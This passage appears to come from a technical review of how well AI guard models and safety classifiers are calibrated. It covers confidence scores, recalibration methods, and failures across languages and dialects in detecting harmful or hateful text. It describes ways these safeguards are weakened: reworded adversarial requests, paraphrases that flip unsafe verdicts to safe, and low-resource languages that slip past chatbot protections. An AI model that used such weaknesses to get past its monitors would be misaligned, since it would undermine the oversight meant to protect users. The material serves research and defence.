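The score depends only on the difference between the two values. A difference of 0 gives 0.50, 2 gives 0.88, and 4 gives 0.98. *OpenGuardrails* (2025) describes a moderation platform that uses this score as the probability that a text is unsafe and applies an adjustable threshold to it. *TWGuard* (2026) uses a slight variant, in which the score is the probability of the first word the model writes, or 1 minus that probability if the word is "safe".

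Rescaling does not make the score match how often texts with that score are harmful. Training helps somewhat, because it rewards scores close to the training labels. But once a model classifies nearly all its training examples correctly, more extreme scores reduce the training error further, even if they don't match how often new texts with those scores are harmful.

Liu and colleagues found that guard models' starting scores can be arbitrary. They gave the models a request that contained only a space. WildGuard, from the Allen Institute for AI, scored it 0.005, Meta's Llama Guard 3 0.095, and the stricter version of Nvidia's Aegis guard 0.71. The original Llama Guard's score rose from 0.25 for the space to 0.82 for the word "unsafe" alone.

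A reply's score can also depend heavily on the request. Liu and colleagues attached a blank reply to 100 safe and 100 unsafe requests and had Llama Guard 3 judge the reply. The average score was 0.37 after the safe requests and 0.84 after the unsafe ones.

### Nine guard models on twelve benchmarks

The October 2024 study by Liu and colleagues was the first systematic test of guard models' calibration. It tested nine models on twelve benchmarks, which are public collections of labelled requests or replies. WildGuard had the lowest average ECE on requests, 14.4%, and MD-Judge had the lowest on replies, 11.4%. Both are above the 10% mark for poor calibration.

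Llama Guard, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard gave most of their verdicts with more than 90% confidence, and they were wrong more often than that confidence implied. Overconfidence was common, but MD-Judge and the two Aegis guards did not show it.

The researchers also used adversarial requests, which attackers had reworded or disguised to get past a chatbot's safeguards. WildGuard's F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) was 92.8% on these requests, but its ECE was 34.9%.

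Most of that error must come from underconfidence, meaning verdicts that were right more often than their confidence implied. An F1 of 92.8% means that at most 13.4% of the verdicts were wrong, and overconfidence can't add more to ECE than the share of wrong verdicts, so underconfidence accounts for at least 21 of the 34.9 points. The disguises apparently lowered many scores towards 0.5 but not below it, so a system with a threshold of 0.9 could have missed many requests that WildGuard classified correctly.

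Calibration also depended on which chatbot had written the reply. Across ten chatbots in the adversarial test, Llama Guard's ECE ranged from 10.5% on replies from Llama 2 to 49.4% on replies from Solar. These extremes come from only 69 and 45 replies, so they exaggerate the typical difference, but a gap of 39 points is unlikely to be due to chance alone. WildGuard's ECE ranged from 9.2% to 37.3% across the same chatbots.

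Liu and colleagues suggest that guards trained on one model's replies are poorly calibrated on replies from other models. Llama Guard was trained on replies from Meta's own Llama models, which is consistent with its low expected calibration error (ECE) on Llama 2's replies. Llama Guard 3 fits this explanation less well, with an ECE of 27.4% on Llama 2's replies. All nine guards had an ECE of 0.0% on replies from GPT-4, which mostly refused the requests in plain terms that were easy to classify.

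A guard model's calibration can vary with the source of a text, as it can with language or dialect. A company that replaces its chatbot may therefore need to recalibrate its guard model, even if the guard model hasn't changed.

### From benchmarks to live traffic

Two of the seven request benchmarks contain only harmful requests, 100 in one and 239 in the other. In ToxicChat, a benchmark of real requests to an online chatbot, 12.7% are harmful. A guard's expected calibration error (ECE) depends on the share of harmful requests, even if the way it scores each type of request, harmful or harmless, stays the same across benchmarks.

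Suppose a guard scores 80% of harmful messages 0.9 and the other 20% 0.1. It scores 10% of harmless messages 0.9 and the other 90% 0.1. The table shows what happens when only the share of harmful messages changes:

| Harmful share of all messages | Harmful share of messages scored 0.9 | ECE, confidence in the chosen label | ECE, probability of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 0.10 | 0.26 |
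| 50% | 89% | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 1% | 7% | 0.00 | 0.18 |

Liu and colleagues measured the quantity in the third column. When 1% of messages are harmful, the guard is 90% confident in every verdict and right 90% of the time, so its ECE is almost zero. But 93 of every 100 messages it scores 0.9 are harmless, and an operator who read 0.9 as the probability of harm would block them all. The published figures could therefore overstate or understate calibration error on live traffic, depending on the guard and on which definition of ECE matters to the operator.

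*Safety Reconstructed* (Lek, Mălan and colleagues, 2026) shows how much a guard model's ECE can depend on the benchmark. On a collection in which half the replies were harmful, the smallest version of IBM's Granite Guardian had an ECE of 5.4%, compared with 35.4% for the smallest version of Google's ShieldGemma. On harmless requests that merely sound dangerous, such as how to kill a mosquito, Granite Guardian had the higher ECE, at 65.4% compared with 6.4% for ShieldGemma. The texts also differed, so the share of harmful content explains only part of the reversal.

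### Stretching and shifting the scores

*Temperature scaling* divides the difference between the two raw values by a number $T$:

$$p' = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(z_{\text{unsafe}}-z_{\text{safe}})/T}}.$$

A temperature above 1 pulls scores towards 0.5. With $T = 2$, a score of 0.98 becomes 0.88 and a score of 0.02 becomes 0.12. Engineers choose the $T$ that makes the labels of a held-out set most probable. No score crosses 0.5, so decisions at that threshold stay the same, but decisions at a threshold of 0.9 can change. In the last row of the table above, scores of 0.9 should fall to 0.07, but no temperature can move them below 0.5.

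Two other methods shift scores up or down, and neither needs labels. Both compare a score $p$ with a reference score $q$:

$$p' = \frac{p/q}{p/q + (1-p)/(1-q)}.$$

In *contextual calibration*, $q$ is the guard's score for an input without content, such as a single space. In *batch calibration*, $q$ is the average score over a batch of unlabelled messages. In both cases $p'$ is above 0.5 exactly when $p$ is above $q$, so using a threshold of 0.5 on $p'$ is the same as using a threshold of $q$ on $p$.

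WildGuard gives a single space a score of 0.005, so contextual calibration raises a score of 0.01 to 0.67. Batch calibration in effect treats messages that score above the batch average as probably harmful, which is roughly reasonable when half the batch is harmful. In live traffic, the average score might be 0.02, so a message that scored 0.03 would count as probably harmful.

The table averages the guards' mean ECEs from the trials by Liu and colleagues. All nine guards could judge replies, and six could also judge requests.

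| Adjustment | Requests: average ECE | Guards improved, of 6 | Replies: average ECE | Guards improved, of 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.1% | – | 21.3% | – |
| Temperature scaling | 20.5% | 4 | 19.8% | 8 |
| Contextual calibration | 21.5% | 5 | 26.4% | 2 |
| Batch calibration | 25.7% | 0 | 21.4% | 5 |

Liu and colleagues conclude that contextual calibration works best for requests and temperature scaling for replies, but the evidence for contextual calibration is weak. It improved five guards by 0.2 to 2.9 points and made WildGuard, the best of the six, 9.7 points worse. WildGuard's ECE fell to 0.2% or less on the two benchmarks that contain only harmful requests, but rose from 33.8% to 58.7% on OpenAI's moderation benchmark, where 31% of requests are harmful. Shifting WildGuard's scores so that almost every request looks harmful would produce this pattern.

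Temperature scaling might have done better if the temperatures had been chosen on data more like the test messages. The researchers chose each guard's temperature on one benchmark of 450 requests and used it everywhere. In a further test, they chose it on 100 examples from the same source as the test messages. This lowered Llama Guard's ECE on the test requests from 28.6% to 19.9%, while the benchmark temperature lowered it only to 26.0%. For Llama Guard 3's verdicts on replies, the new temperature lowered ECE from 11.1% to 8.6%, while the benchmark temperature raised it to 13.0%. A temperature that suits one kind of text can therefore be wrong for another, and a single temperature also ignores any differences between identity groups.

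### Newer guard models and newer tests

Some studies from 2026 report lower calibration errors, but it is unclear whether better models are the reason. Llama Guard 3 had an ECE of about 14% on each of three request benchmarks in the 2024 study, but 7% to 8% when Lek and colleagues tested it on the same three. Differences in the test set-up must explain the change.

Newer guards were not generally better calibrated than older ones in the same test either. Across seven benchmarks, Lek and colleagues measured an average ECE of 9.5% for Llama Guard 3, 12.7% for its successor, Llama Guard 4, and 13.8% for the largest version of Alibaba's Qwen3Guard. Their own design, LLaDA-Guard, had the lowest average, 8.75%. LLaDA-Guard hides parts of a text and measures how well a language model fills them in, first assuming the text is unsafe and then assuming it is safe. Its score reflects how much better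 the model does under the first assumption.

Even this score is a probability only if we also assume that half of all texts are harmful. If 1% were harmful, about 8% of the texts that LLaDA-Guard scored 0.9 would be harmful. On the harmless requests that sound dangerous, LLaDA-Guard's ECE was 15.1%, twice that of Llama Guard 3.

A guard's configuration can affect its calibration as much as the choice of guard. *UniGuard* (Pham, Vu and colleagues, 2026) reports an ECE of 4.5% for the smallest Qwen3Guard on OpenAI's benchmark, while Lek and colleagues found 28.8%. Lek and colleagues used the guard's strict mode, which counts borderline content as unsafe, and that may explain much of the gap.

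Pham and colleagues also tested guards on formats the guards had not been trained on, including logs of AI agents (models that carry out tasks with software tools) and texts to be judged against a supplied written policy. Every open guard had an ECE above 30% on at least one such format. The smallest Qwen3Guard had an ECE below 10% on ordinary requests and replies, but between 39% and 50% on all three unfamiliar benchmarks.

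They then retrained that guard on 1,000 cases, each written in several formats, with a penalty that was larger for overconfidence than for underconfidence. Its average ECE on the unfamiliar benchmarks fell to 7.9%, compared with 18.5% when they replaced the penalty with temperature scaling and 15.3% with contextual calibration. The training cases were partly synthetic, so the gain may be smaller on real logs.

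Companies also use general language models as moderators. Hu (2026), in *Safety-Flag*, compared six such models with four guards on the same English texts, about half of which were harmful. The average ECE was 0.13 for the guards and 0.205 for the general models. Using a single temperature for each general model, between 2.7 and 9.0, cut its ECE by a factor of 2.8 to 6. This improvement is far larger than in the 2024 results for guards, but Hu chose each temperature on one half of a collection and tested it on the other, so the texts were unusually well matched.

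Some models with low ECE were still poor moderators. The general model OLMo-2-7B had one of the lowest ECEs, 0.127, but missed 54% of harmful texts. Llama-3.1-8B had an ECE of 0.03 on harmful texts and 0.73 on harmless ones, because it flagged 85% of the harmless ones. In traffic where harm is rare, its overall ECE would be much closer to 0.73. Hu also had the six general models state their confidence on a scale from 1 to 10, and for all of them the stated confidence was better calibrated than the score derived from the raw values.

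*When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) found that 99.8% of the scores from one guard that writes out its reasoning before the verdict were 0 or 1. This is probably because once the written reasoning reaches a conclusion, the guard gives the matching verdict a probability near 1, even if the reasoning is wrong. At a threshold that flagged only 1% of harmless texts, the guard kept about a tenth of its recall. A guard in the same study that gave only a label had an ECE of 4.3%, which temperature scaling with a single temperature reduced to 1.5%.

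Temperature scaling can't separate scores that all equal 1, a limit that *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (2026) describes for scientific question answering. Reasoning does not always worsen calibration, though. In Hu's comparison, a reasoning version of Llama-3.1-8B had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.109, compared with 0.368 for the ordinary version.

Rewording a reply can also change its score, even when the meaning stays much the same. In *Guarding the Meaning*, Pinneri and Louizos (2025) compare two chatbot refusals. One guard's scores imply a 0.02 probability of harm for "I am sorry, I cannot answer that" and 0.59 for "I cannot engage in unsafe conversations". They tested six guards on sets of paraphrases. When a guard had confidently classified the original reply as unsafe, it classified at least one paraphrase as safe in 36% to 75% of sets. The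 opposite change, from confidently safe to unsafe, occurred in fewer than 1% of sets.

Those rates are probably too high, because a small language model wrote and checked the paraphrases, and some changed the meaning. For example, it rewrote "Don't let anyone in" as "Prevent any unauthorized access". Still, training the guards to give paraphrases similar scores reduced ECE by up to 40% without new harm labels. Sensitivity to wording could also affect scores for text in dialects, whose speakers often word the same meaning differently. However, Hu reports no results by dialect, and Pinneri and Louizos tested invented styles such as pirate talk rather than dialects.

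## How scores change from one language to another

A classifier that works well in English can produce scores that are consistently too high or too low in another language, or it can lose the ability to rank harmful messages above harmless ones because it captures too little of the text's meaning. Recalibration can correct only the first problem, as with any group.

### Shifted scores and lost ranking

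A guard model's score depends on the difference between its raw values for "unsafe" and "safe". Suppose that difference is 2 higher for every message in one language than for the same message in English. A message that would score 0.12 in English then scores 0.50, so a system with a threshold of 0.5 flags every message that would have scored at least 0.12 in English, including many harmless ones. If the difference is 2 lower instead, the system flags only messages that would have scored at least 0.88 in English, and it misses more harmful messages. Neither shift changes the order of the messages, so the AUC within the language stays the same, and subtracting or adding 2 to the difference restores the English scores.

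Losing the ability to rank harmful messages above harmless ones affects the error rates differently. A classifier that cannot rank at all flags the same share of harmful messages as of harmless ones, so its false-positive rate and miss rate add up to 100% at any threshold. If it flags 70% of both, its false-positive rate is 70% and its miss rate is 30%. If it flags 20% of both, the rates are 20% and 80%.

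*Cross-lingual Calibration of Pre-Generation Success Probes for Multilingual LLM Routing* (Paganelli, Civelli and colleagues, 2026) reports a case in which scores shifted between languages but the ranking mostly held. The researchers studied mathematics rather than harm detection. They trained probes, small models that read a language model's internal activations, to predict whether the language model would solve a problem. A probe trained only on English problems ranked problems in nine other languages almost as well as probes trained in each language (average AUC of 0.729 versus 0.758), but its calibration error was four times as high (ECE of 0.125 versus 0.031).

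One likely reason is that base rates differ between languages. The language model solved 72% of problems in English and 15% in Swahili, so a probe fitted to English success rates will tend to overestimate success in Swahili. A probe trained on the same number of problems, spread over all ten languages, had an ECE of 0.043. Rescaling the English probe's scores by the same adjustment in every language lowered its ECE only to 0.099, probably because each language needed a different correction.

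### Five systems in eleven languages

The most direct test of both effects in harm detection is an October 2026 study of eleven languages by Sabadin and colleagues. They used HateCheck and Multilingual HateCheck, collections of short test sentences that native-speaking experts wrote or checked. For each language, they took about 900 harmless sentences that resemble hate, such as one that quotes a hateful remark to condemn it, and about 140 sentences of implicit hate, which contain no slurs, swearing or explicit insults.

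Besides the word list described earlier, they tested an open toxicity classifier, two sizes of Qwen3Guard, and PolyGuard, a guard model for 17 languages. The table gives the percentage of harmless sentences each system flagged, followed by the percentage of implicit hate it missed.

| Language | Toxicity classifier | Small Qwen3Guard | Large Qwen3Guard | PolyGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 51.8 / 42.1 | 41.3 / 15.0 | 26.2 / 8.6 | 60.7 / 0.7 |
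| Mandarin | 61.8 / 18.6 | 40.0 / 27.9 | 23.0 / 24.3 | 61.2 / 5.7 |
| Spanish | 55.7 / 29.3 | 48.9 / 19.3 | 30.5 / 9.3 | 63.5 / 4.3 |
| Italian | 46.5 / 38.6 | 49.0 / 24.3 | 26.1 / 11.4 | 59.1 / 1.4 |
| Dutch | 39.1 / 37.1 | 45.7 / 25.7 | 25.1 / 10.0 | 58.9 / 2.1 |
| German | 51.8 / 40.0 | 49.9 / 33.1 | 31.0 / 15.9 | 65.4 / 5.5 |
| Portuguese | 57.8 / 24.6 | 43.8 / 28.3 | 25.6 / 12.3 | 63.6 / 3.6 |
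| French | 41.9 / 54.3 | 42.0 / 25.0 | 30.3 / 12.1 | 63.0 / 5.0 |
| Polish | 40.7 / 45.7 | 43.5 / 42.1 | 31.1 / 18.6 | 63.9 / 2.9 |
| Arabic | 43.9 / 51.7 | 43.4 / 49.7 | 28.7 / 63.4 | 69.0 / 15.9 |
| Hindi in Latin letters | 57.7 / 18.6 | 22.7 / 72.1 | 19.9 / 77.1 | 56.7 / 40.0 |

The next table shows how well each system ranked implicit hate above the harmless sentences. The last column gives the balanced accuracy of individual native-speaking annotators, which is the average of their accuracy on hateful sentences and their accuracy on harmless ones. For yes-or-no decisions, balanced accuracy equals AUC, so the columns are comparable.

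| Language | Toxicity classifier | Small Qwen3Guard | Large Qwen3Guard | PolyGuard | Annotators |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.52 | 0.73 | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.99 |
| Mandarin | 0.62 | 0.66 | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.85 |
| Spanish | 0.58 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.93 |
| Italian | 0.56 | 0.65 | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.96 |
| Dutch | 0.63 | 0.65 | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| German | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.91 |
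| Portuguese | 0.62 | 0.66 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.92 |
| French | 0.53 | 0.68 | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.70 |
| Polish | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.95 |
| Arabic | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.86 |
| Hindi in Latin letters | 0.64 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.92 |

The toxicity classifier's typical score on harmless sentences ranged from 0.03 in French to 0.83 in Portuguese. At a threshold of 0.5 in every language, it missed more than half of the implicit hate in French but only a quarter in Portuguese, where it flagged more harmless sentences. Across the eleven languages, it had fewer misses where it had more false flags (a correlation of −0.73). Sabadin and colleagues conclude that the classifier's calibration in each language determined which kind of error it made there. The word list had a stronger trade-off (−0.91) because it contains far more usable words for some languages than for others.

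The range from 0.03 to 0.83 exaggerates the shift. The French figure of 0.03 can't be a mean, because 41.9% of the harmless French sentences scored 0.5 or more, which alone would put the mean above 0.2. If it is a median, most scores must lie near 0 or 1, and the median jumps from one end to the other once more than half the scores are high. The share of sentences scoring 0.5 or more was 42% in French and 58% in Portuguese, a real but much smaller difference.

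Recalibration would not have made this classifier useful on these sentences either. Its false-positive rate and miss rate add up to between 76% and 96% in every language, not far from the 100% expected from flagging at random. Separate thresholds could give French and Portuguese a similar mix of errors, but they would not reduce errors overall.

The larger guard models had an average AUC of 0.81 in nine of the languages, compared with 0.65 for the small Qwen3Guard. In Arabic and romanised Hindi (Hindi written in Latin letters), all three guards had AUCs between 0.54 and 0.59. Native speakers could tell the same sentences apart, with a balanced accuracy of 0.86 in Arabic and 0.92 in Hindi. Choosing the larger Qwen3Guard for its better average would therefore have widened the gap between languages.

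In romanised Hindi, two guards failed to rank hateful sentences above harmless ones, but they made different errors. The large Qwen3Guard flagged 19.9% of the harmless sentences and 22.9% of the hateful ones, so it gave speakers little protection. PolyGuard flagged 56.7% and 60.0%, so it would have blocked much of their ordinary speech. The toxicity classifier missed only 18.6% of implicit hate in romanised Hindi and had its highest AUC there, which suggests that the weakness lies in particular systems rather than in the spelling.

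PolyGuard flagged more harmless sentences in Arabic than in any other language. It also missed 15.9% of implicit hate in Arabic, nearly three times its miss rate in any other language except Hindi. Sabadin and colleagues present this as one system both silencing a community and failing to protect it. The evidence for the misses is good, but the evidence for extra false flags in Arabic is weak, because PolyGuard's highest and lowest false-flag rates across languages differ by 12.3 points and chance alone would produce a gap of about 12.6.

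In 51 of the 55 combinations of system and language, the system scored reliably below native speakers. Three of the four exceptions were guards tested in French, where the native speakers' score was low because the annotators had labelled 55% of the supposedly harmless sentences hateful.

The test's examples of implicit hate come from only about 20 sentence templates per language, and the sentences are not translations of one another, so some languages may have harder cases. None of the eleven languages is low-resource, so the test probably understates the differences that speakers of smaller languages face. HateCheck has also been public since 2021, so some of the systems may have been trained on it.

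The guards were also doing a task they weren't built for, because they normally judge requests to a chatbot. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), Astroware AI's report on its own guard model, explains that an insult should score near zero because it asks the chatbot for nothing harmful. A different definition of harm could account for many of the misses, but it doesn't explain why the same guard would catch most implicit hate in nine languages and miss most of it in two.

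All three researchers have ties to Tuteliq, a company that Sabadin founded and runs. It develops the kind of system the paper favours. The researchers didn't test any Tuteliq product, and they released their code and every system's output on every sentence, so others can check the figures.

### Confidence outside English

Other researchers have measured calibration across languages directly, mostly on exam questions instead of harmful messages. Their results are relevant here because companies build guard models from the same kinds of language models. *Beyond the Final Layer* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested models from eight families on human-translated multiple-choice questions. LLaMA3's ECE was 4.6% in English and averaged 23.1% in the other languages, where the model was usually underconfident.

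The gap between English and other languages was much smaller for some models. Qwen3, trained on 119 languages, had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 12.1% in English and 13.7% in other languages. Its predecessor Qwen2.5, trained on 29 languages, had ECEs of 15.8% and 21.2%. Only Olmo3 was better calibrated outside English, but the difference was slight and its ECE was above 27% in both cases.

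A model could also have a low ECE while doing little better than guessing. LLaMA3's ECE in Yoruba was 8.2%, better than its 13.9% in French, but it answered only 27.4% of the Yoruba questions correctly, where guessing among four options would give 25%. Its low confidence happened to match its low accuracy. Its Chinese result, an ECE of 41.9% with accuracy below guessing, looks like the product of a fault in the test. Leaving that result out lowers LLaMA3's average ECE outside English by only about a point.

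A language model processes text in a series of layers, and its output probabilities come from the last one. Zhou and colleagues found that calibration in English kept improving up to the last layer, but in most other languages it got worse over the last few. They suggest that training centred on English adapts the final layers to English at the expense of other languages.

Further training can also raise confidence without adding knowledge. Huang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning*, trained models to follow instructions using data mainly in high-resource languages, then gave them exam questions in 42 languages. Training on one dataset raised a small Gemma model's accuracy from 32.6% to 37.2%, but raised its ECE from 5.1% to 31.7%. With label smoothing, which trains a model towards slightly less than full certainty,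 the ECE was 4.4% and the accuracy was almost the same. In Yoruba, which the training data did not include, models grew more confident without becoming more accurate. Guard models go through similar training, so they may become overconfident too, but the study did not test any.

Du, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) ran the study closest to moderation, *Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence*. They tested 25 decision models, which are language models trained to return a probability for each possible answer, in 14 languages and on seven kinds of task, including content safety. They compared each language with English on matching items. For each model, they also found the threshold at which its accepted answers were 95% accurate in English. The table shows the results for some of the other languages, averaged over all tasks and models.

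| Language | Change in accuracy, points | Change in confidence, points | Accuracy at the English threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tamil | −7.8 | −5.0 | 90.0% |
| Swahili | −7.3 | −3.9 | 90.6% |
| Hindi | −4.8 | −2.9 | 91.3% |
| Thai | −5.0 | −2.4 | 91.8% |
| Arabic | −4.1 | −1.8 | 92.4% |
| Chinese | −2.2 | −1.0 | 93.1% |
| German | −1.7 | −0.9 | 93.6% |
| Malay | −1.6 | −1.3 | 93.8% |

On average, confidence fell only half as much as accuracy. An application that accepts any answer above the English threshold will therefore be wrong on 10% of accepted answers in Tamil, compared with 5% in English. Content safety was worse than the average task, with accuracy falling by 4.3 points and confidence by 1.3. In Swahili, safety accuracy fell by 15 points, 11.6 points more than confidence, which was the largest gap for any combination of task type and language.

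Both effects contributed to the Tamil errors. The models' confidence separated right answers from wrong ones less well in Tamil than in English, with AUCs of 85.3% and 89.5%. A stricter threshold could restore 95% accuracy, but the models would then answer only 60% of the Tamil items, compared with 85% in English. Adjusting the temperature separately for each language cut the average ECE modestly, from 4.1% to 2.9%, and left accuracy unchanged.

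In these studies, LLaMA3 was mostly underconfident outside English, while most decision models became more overconfident. Because the direction of the error varies, a company can't apply a standard correction to all non-English text and has to measure its own model in each language.

### Suspected causes

A shortage of training text is the best-supported cause of these differences between languages. Zhou and colleagues found that probabilities tended to be more accurate in languages with a larger share of the web's pages (the rank correlation between that share and the error was −0.59). The base model also matters. Du and colleagues found that all eight models built on Qwen3.8 lost between 13.6 and 17.8 points of accuracy in Tamil, while the other 17 lost between 2.9 and 5.7. The two groups hardly differed in German and Spanish, so tests in such widely used languages would not have revealed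 the problem.

Safety training data is even scarcer, and developers often fill the gap by translating English examples with software. The HaloGuard team found that translation models sometimes refused to translate harmful requests, and at least one Swahili refusal entered the data as if it were a user's message. More than a quarter of one model's Yoruba output was repetitive nonsense. In a trial with Amharic, the automatic check rejected 29 of 30 translations that manual review found accurate, so the team switched it off for Amharic, Hausa and Yoruba, the languages with the least training data.

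Translation also changes style. The same team noticed that language models turn slang and abrupt messages into polite, standard prose unless instructed otherwise. A classifier trained on such text may have no examples of how people write in the language online.

If only harmful training examples are translated, a classifier can learn to associate a script itself with harm. An early version of HaloGuard was trained on harmful text in many languages but harmless text only in English. It learned to treat non-Latin script as a sign of harm, and rated the Chinese for "the weather is nice today" as almost certainly unsafe. If every Chinese example in the training data is harmful, a score of 1 for any Chinese text is perfectly calibrated on that data. Classifiers trained on Wikipedia comments made a similar error with the word "gay". The HaloGuard team then paired each translated harmful request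 with a harmless one on the same topic, in 46 languages.

That reduced the problem but did not end it. The table gives the HaloGuard team's results on a translated benchmark of requests in 17 languages. The larger model has five times as many parameters (the internal values set during training) as the smaller one.

| Language group | Smaller model: false positives | Smaller model: missed | Larger model: false positives | Larger model: missed |
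|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 22.1% | 0.3% | 16.1% | 0.3% |
| European | 16.2% | 1.0% | 12.7% | 1.3% |
| Chinese, Japanese, Korean | 22.5% | 1.4% | 17.6% | 1.9% |
| Arabic | 22.9% | 2.0% | 17.8% | 2.6% |
| Indic | 68.5% | 5.8% | 60.7% | 9.3% |
| Southeast Asian | 62.7% | 8.7% | 52.6% | 12.0% |

The last two group names are misleading because each group contains only one language in this benchmark, Hindi for Indic and Thai for Southeast Asian. The report's overall average of 23.9% can be reproduced only by counting each of them once. The report also compares these rates with an English false-positive rate of 4.3%, which comes from other benchmarks. On this benchmark, Chinese, Japanese, Korean and Arabic had about the same rate as English, so an unfamiliar script can't be the whole explanation.

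Scores in Hindi and Thai lean towards "unsafe", but an upward shift can't be the whole explanation. A shift alone would have lowered the miss rate, yet misses rose too, so the guard must also be worse at ranking harmful text above harmless text in these two languages. The HaloGuard team attributes the problem to a small share of harmful training examples, 28.7% for Indic languages and 30.1% for Southeast Asian ones. But the share was even smaller for the European group (26.7%) and for Chinese, Japanese and Korean (25.4%), where the guard did far better, which counts against this explanation.

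Many people mix languages in one message or write their language in another script, and training data rarely reflects either habit. HaloGuard's translated examples each use a single language, and its instructions for Hindi required Devanagari and ruled out Latin letters. A guard trained this way has learned from text in Latin letters, but not from Hindi words spelled with them. This may be why the guards in the eleven-language test did so badly on romanised Hindi, though it is unclear how much of it their training data contained.

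There is less evidence on messages that mix languages. *CREST* (Bansal and Mishra, 2025) tested guards on prompts that switch between languages. The larger version of the paper's own guard, also called CREST, had an F1 score of 92.5%, while DuoGuard, another small multilingual guard, had 53.1%. The prompts came from a collection of attacks on chatbots, so we can learn little from the scores about how often a guard would block harmless messages that mix languages.

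### What multilingual guards claim

Guards that cover many languages are useful to chatbot companies. In 2023, researchers found that harmful requests in low-resource languages often got past chatbots' safeguards. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026), which covers 61 model configurations and 1.9 million responses in ten languages, shows that protection still varies by language and that weak points are more common in low-resource languages.

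The developers of multilingual guards claim wide coverage. *PolyGuard* (2025) describes 1.91 million training examples in 17 languages and reports results that match or exceed those of earlier guards. *PL-Guard* (2025), a study of safety classifiers for Polish, points out that much of that data is machine-translated. Qwen3Guard's developers claim coverage of 119 languages, and the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) includes multilingual results on RTP-LX, a benchmark of toxic prompts.

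A table in *OpenGuardrails*, whose makers offer a competing guard, gives scores on that benchmark by language. It lists one model twice in the same mode with different scores, so small differences in it mean little. The large ones are still informative:

| Guard model | English F1 | Arabic F1 | Indonesian F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large Qwen3Guard, strict mode | 91.5% | 88.2% | 75.2% |
| WildGuard | 93.9% | 17.3% | 41.5% |
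| ShieldGemma | 75.8% | 50.9% | 61.8% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 50.0% | 46.6% | 50.7% |

WildGuard has the best English score and by far the worst Arabic one. Llama Guard 3 scores almost the same in all three languages, but only because it does poorly in each. Qwen3Guard looks strong in Arabic, but the same model missed 63.4% of implicit hate in Arabic in the eleven-language test. The two results are compatible if most toxic prompts in RTP-LX use openly offensive words. Strict mode catches more harm, but in the eleven-language test it would have made the small Qwen3Guard flag at least 78% of harmless sentences in ten of the languages.

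CREST claims to cover 100 languages after training on only 13. Bansal and Mishra grouped languages that a multilingual model represents similarly and trained CREST on one or two from each group. The larger version's average F1 ranged from 82.6% to 86.3% across eleven low-resource languages it wasn't trained on, compared with 86.3% in English. Icelandic had the lowest score, perhaps because software splits its complex word forms into many pieces.

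Such small losses should be read with caution because both the training and test data in these languages were machine-translated. Du and colleagues gave models the same questions translated by humans and by a language model. The models were more accurate on the language model's translation in all 23 comparisons. On a reading test, accuracy was 94.1% for human translations, 97.7% for the language model's and 98.8% for the English originals. Text translated by a language model probably stays closer to the English and is easier for another model to follow. A guard can therefore score almost equally well in every language on translated tests and still do much worse on what people actually write.

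CREST's own results are consistent with this. The larger version's F1 was only 56.8% on a collection of culturally specific material that its developers describe as naturally collected.

Native speakers have built better tests, but mostly for other systems. *AfriHate* (Muhammad, Abdulmumin and colleagues, 2025) contains posts in 15 African languages. The posts come from X and are each labelled abusive, hateful or neutral, according to *AfroXLMR-Social* (2025). Native speakers who knew the local culture labelled the posts, and classifiers' performance depended heavily on the language, according to Sabadin and colleagues' summary. *AfriHate* appeared before PolyGuard, Qwen3Guard, CREST and HaloGuard, so it did not test any of them.

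*AfriGuard* (2026) describes small guard models trained for ten African languages on a mix of English and African-language examples. The models still performed better in English than in the African languages. The paper also warns that a chatbot's garbled reply in a low-resource language can pass for a refusal, which makes the chatbot look safer than it is.

*SEAHateCheck* (Ng, Kumaresan and colleagues, 2026) introduced hate speech tests in Indonesian, Tagalog, Thai and Vietnamese, and added existing ones for four languages used in Singapore. Language models translated the new sentences from English templates, and native speakers then chose, corrected or rewrote the results, so the sentences are not purely native writing. The researchers tested general language models, not guards. OpenAI's o3 was the strongest, with an F1 of 89.0% in Indonesian and 82.6% in Tagalog. Pangea, an open model whose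 multilingual training left out Tagalog, scored 68.3% and 53.8%.

Training the open models on labelled social media posts raised Pangea's Tagalog score to 67.8%, but the Mandarin score of Gemma, Google's open model, fell from 77.0% to 65.0%, possibly because the Mandarin tests include disguised spellings that the training posts lacked.

In most languages the models recognised slurs and direct threats. They did worst on harmless sentences that quote or mention hate to condemn it, and they also did poorly on sentences that negate a hateful statement. In the eleven-language test, the small Qwen3Guard also wrongly flagged about 65% of the sentences that condemned hate.

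## Multicalibration and the algorithms that produce it

A company could recalibrate its scores separately for each language, but the groups it cares about usually overlap. A message in romanised Arabic that mentions religion belongs to the groups "Arabic", "romanised" and "mentions religion", and each group may need a different correction. Multicalibrated scores are calibrated within all these groups at once. Fairly simple algorithms can produce them if there are enough labelled messages.

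### The definition

Hébert-Johnson and colleagues introduced multicalibration in their 2017 paper. Choose a collection $C$ of groups, and write $X$ for everything the system knows about a message and $g(X) = 1$ if the message belongs to group $g$. The scores are multicalibrated if

$$P(Y=1 \mid S=p,\ g(X)=1) = p \quad \text{for every group } g \text{ in } C \text{ and every score } p.$$

Multicalibration applies the condition for calibration within a single group to every group in a collection. The collection can be very large. With 50 yes-or-no features, such as "romanised" or "contains a threat verb", there are 251,175 groups, each consisting of the messages that share a particular set of one to four features.

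Adding groups never makes the calibration conditions contradict each other. Scores equal to each message's true probability of harm given $X$ would be calibrated in every group that $X$ can identify. However, calibrated scores generally can't give groups equal error rates when their base rates differ.

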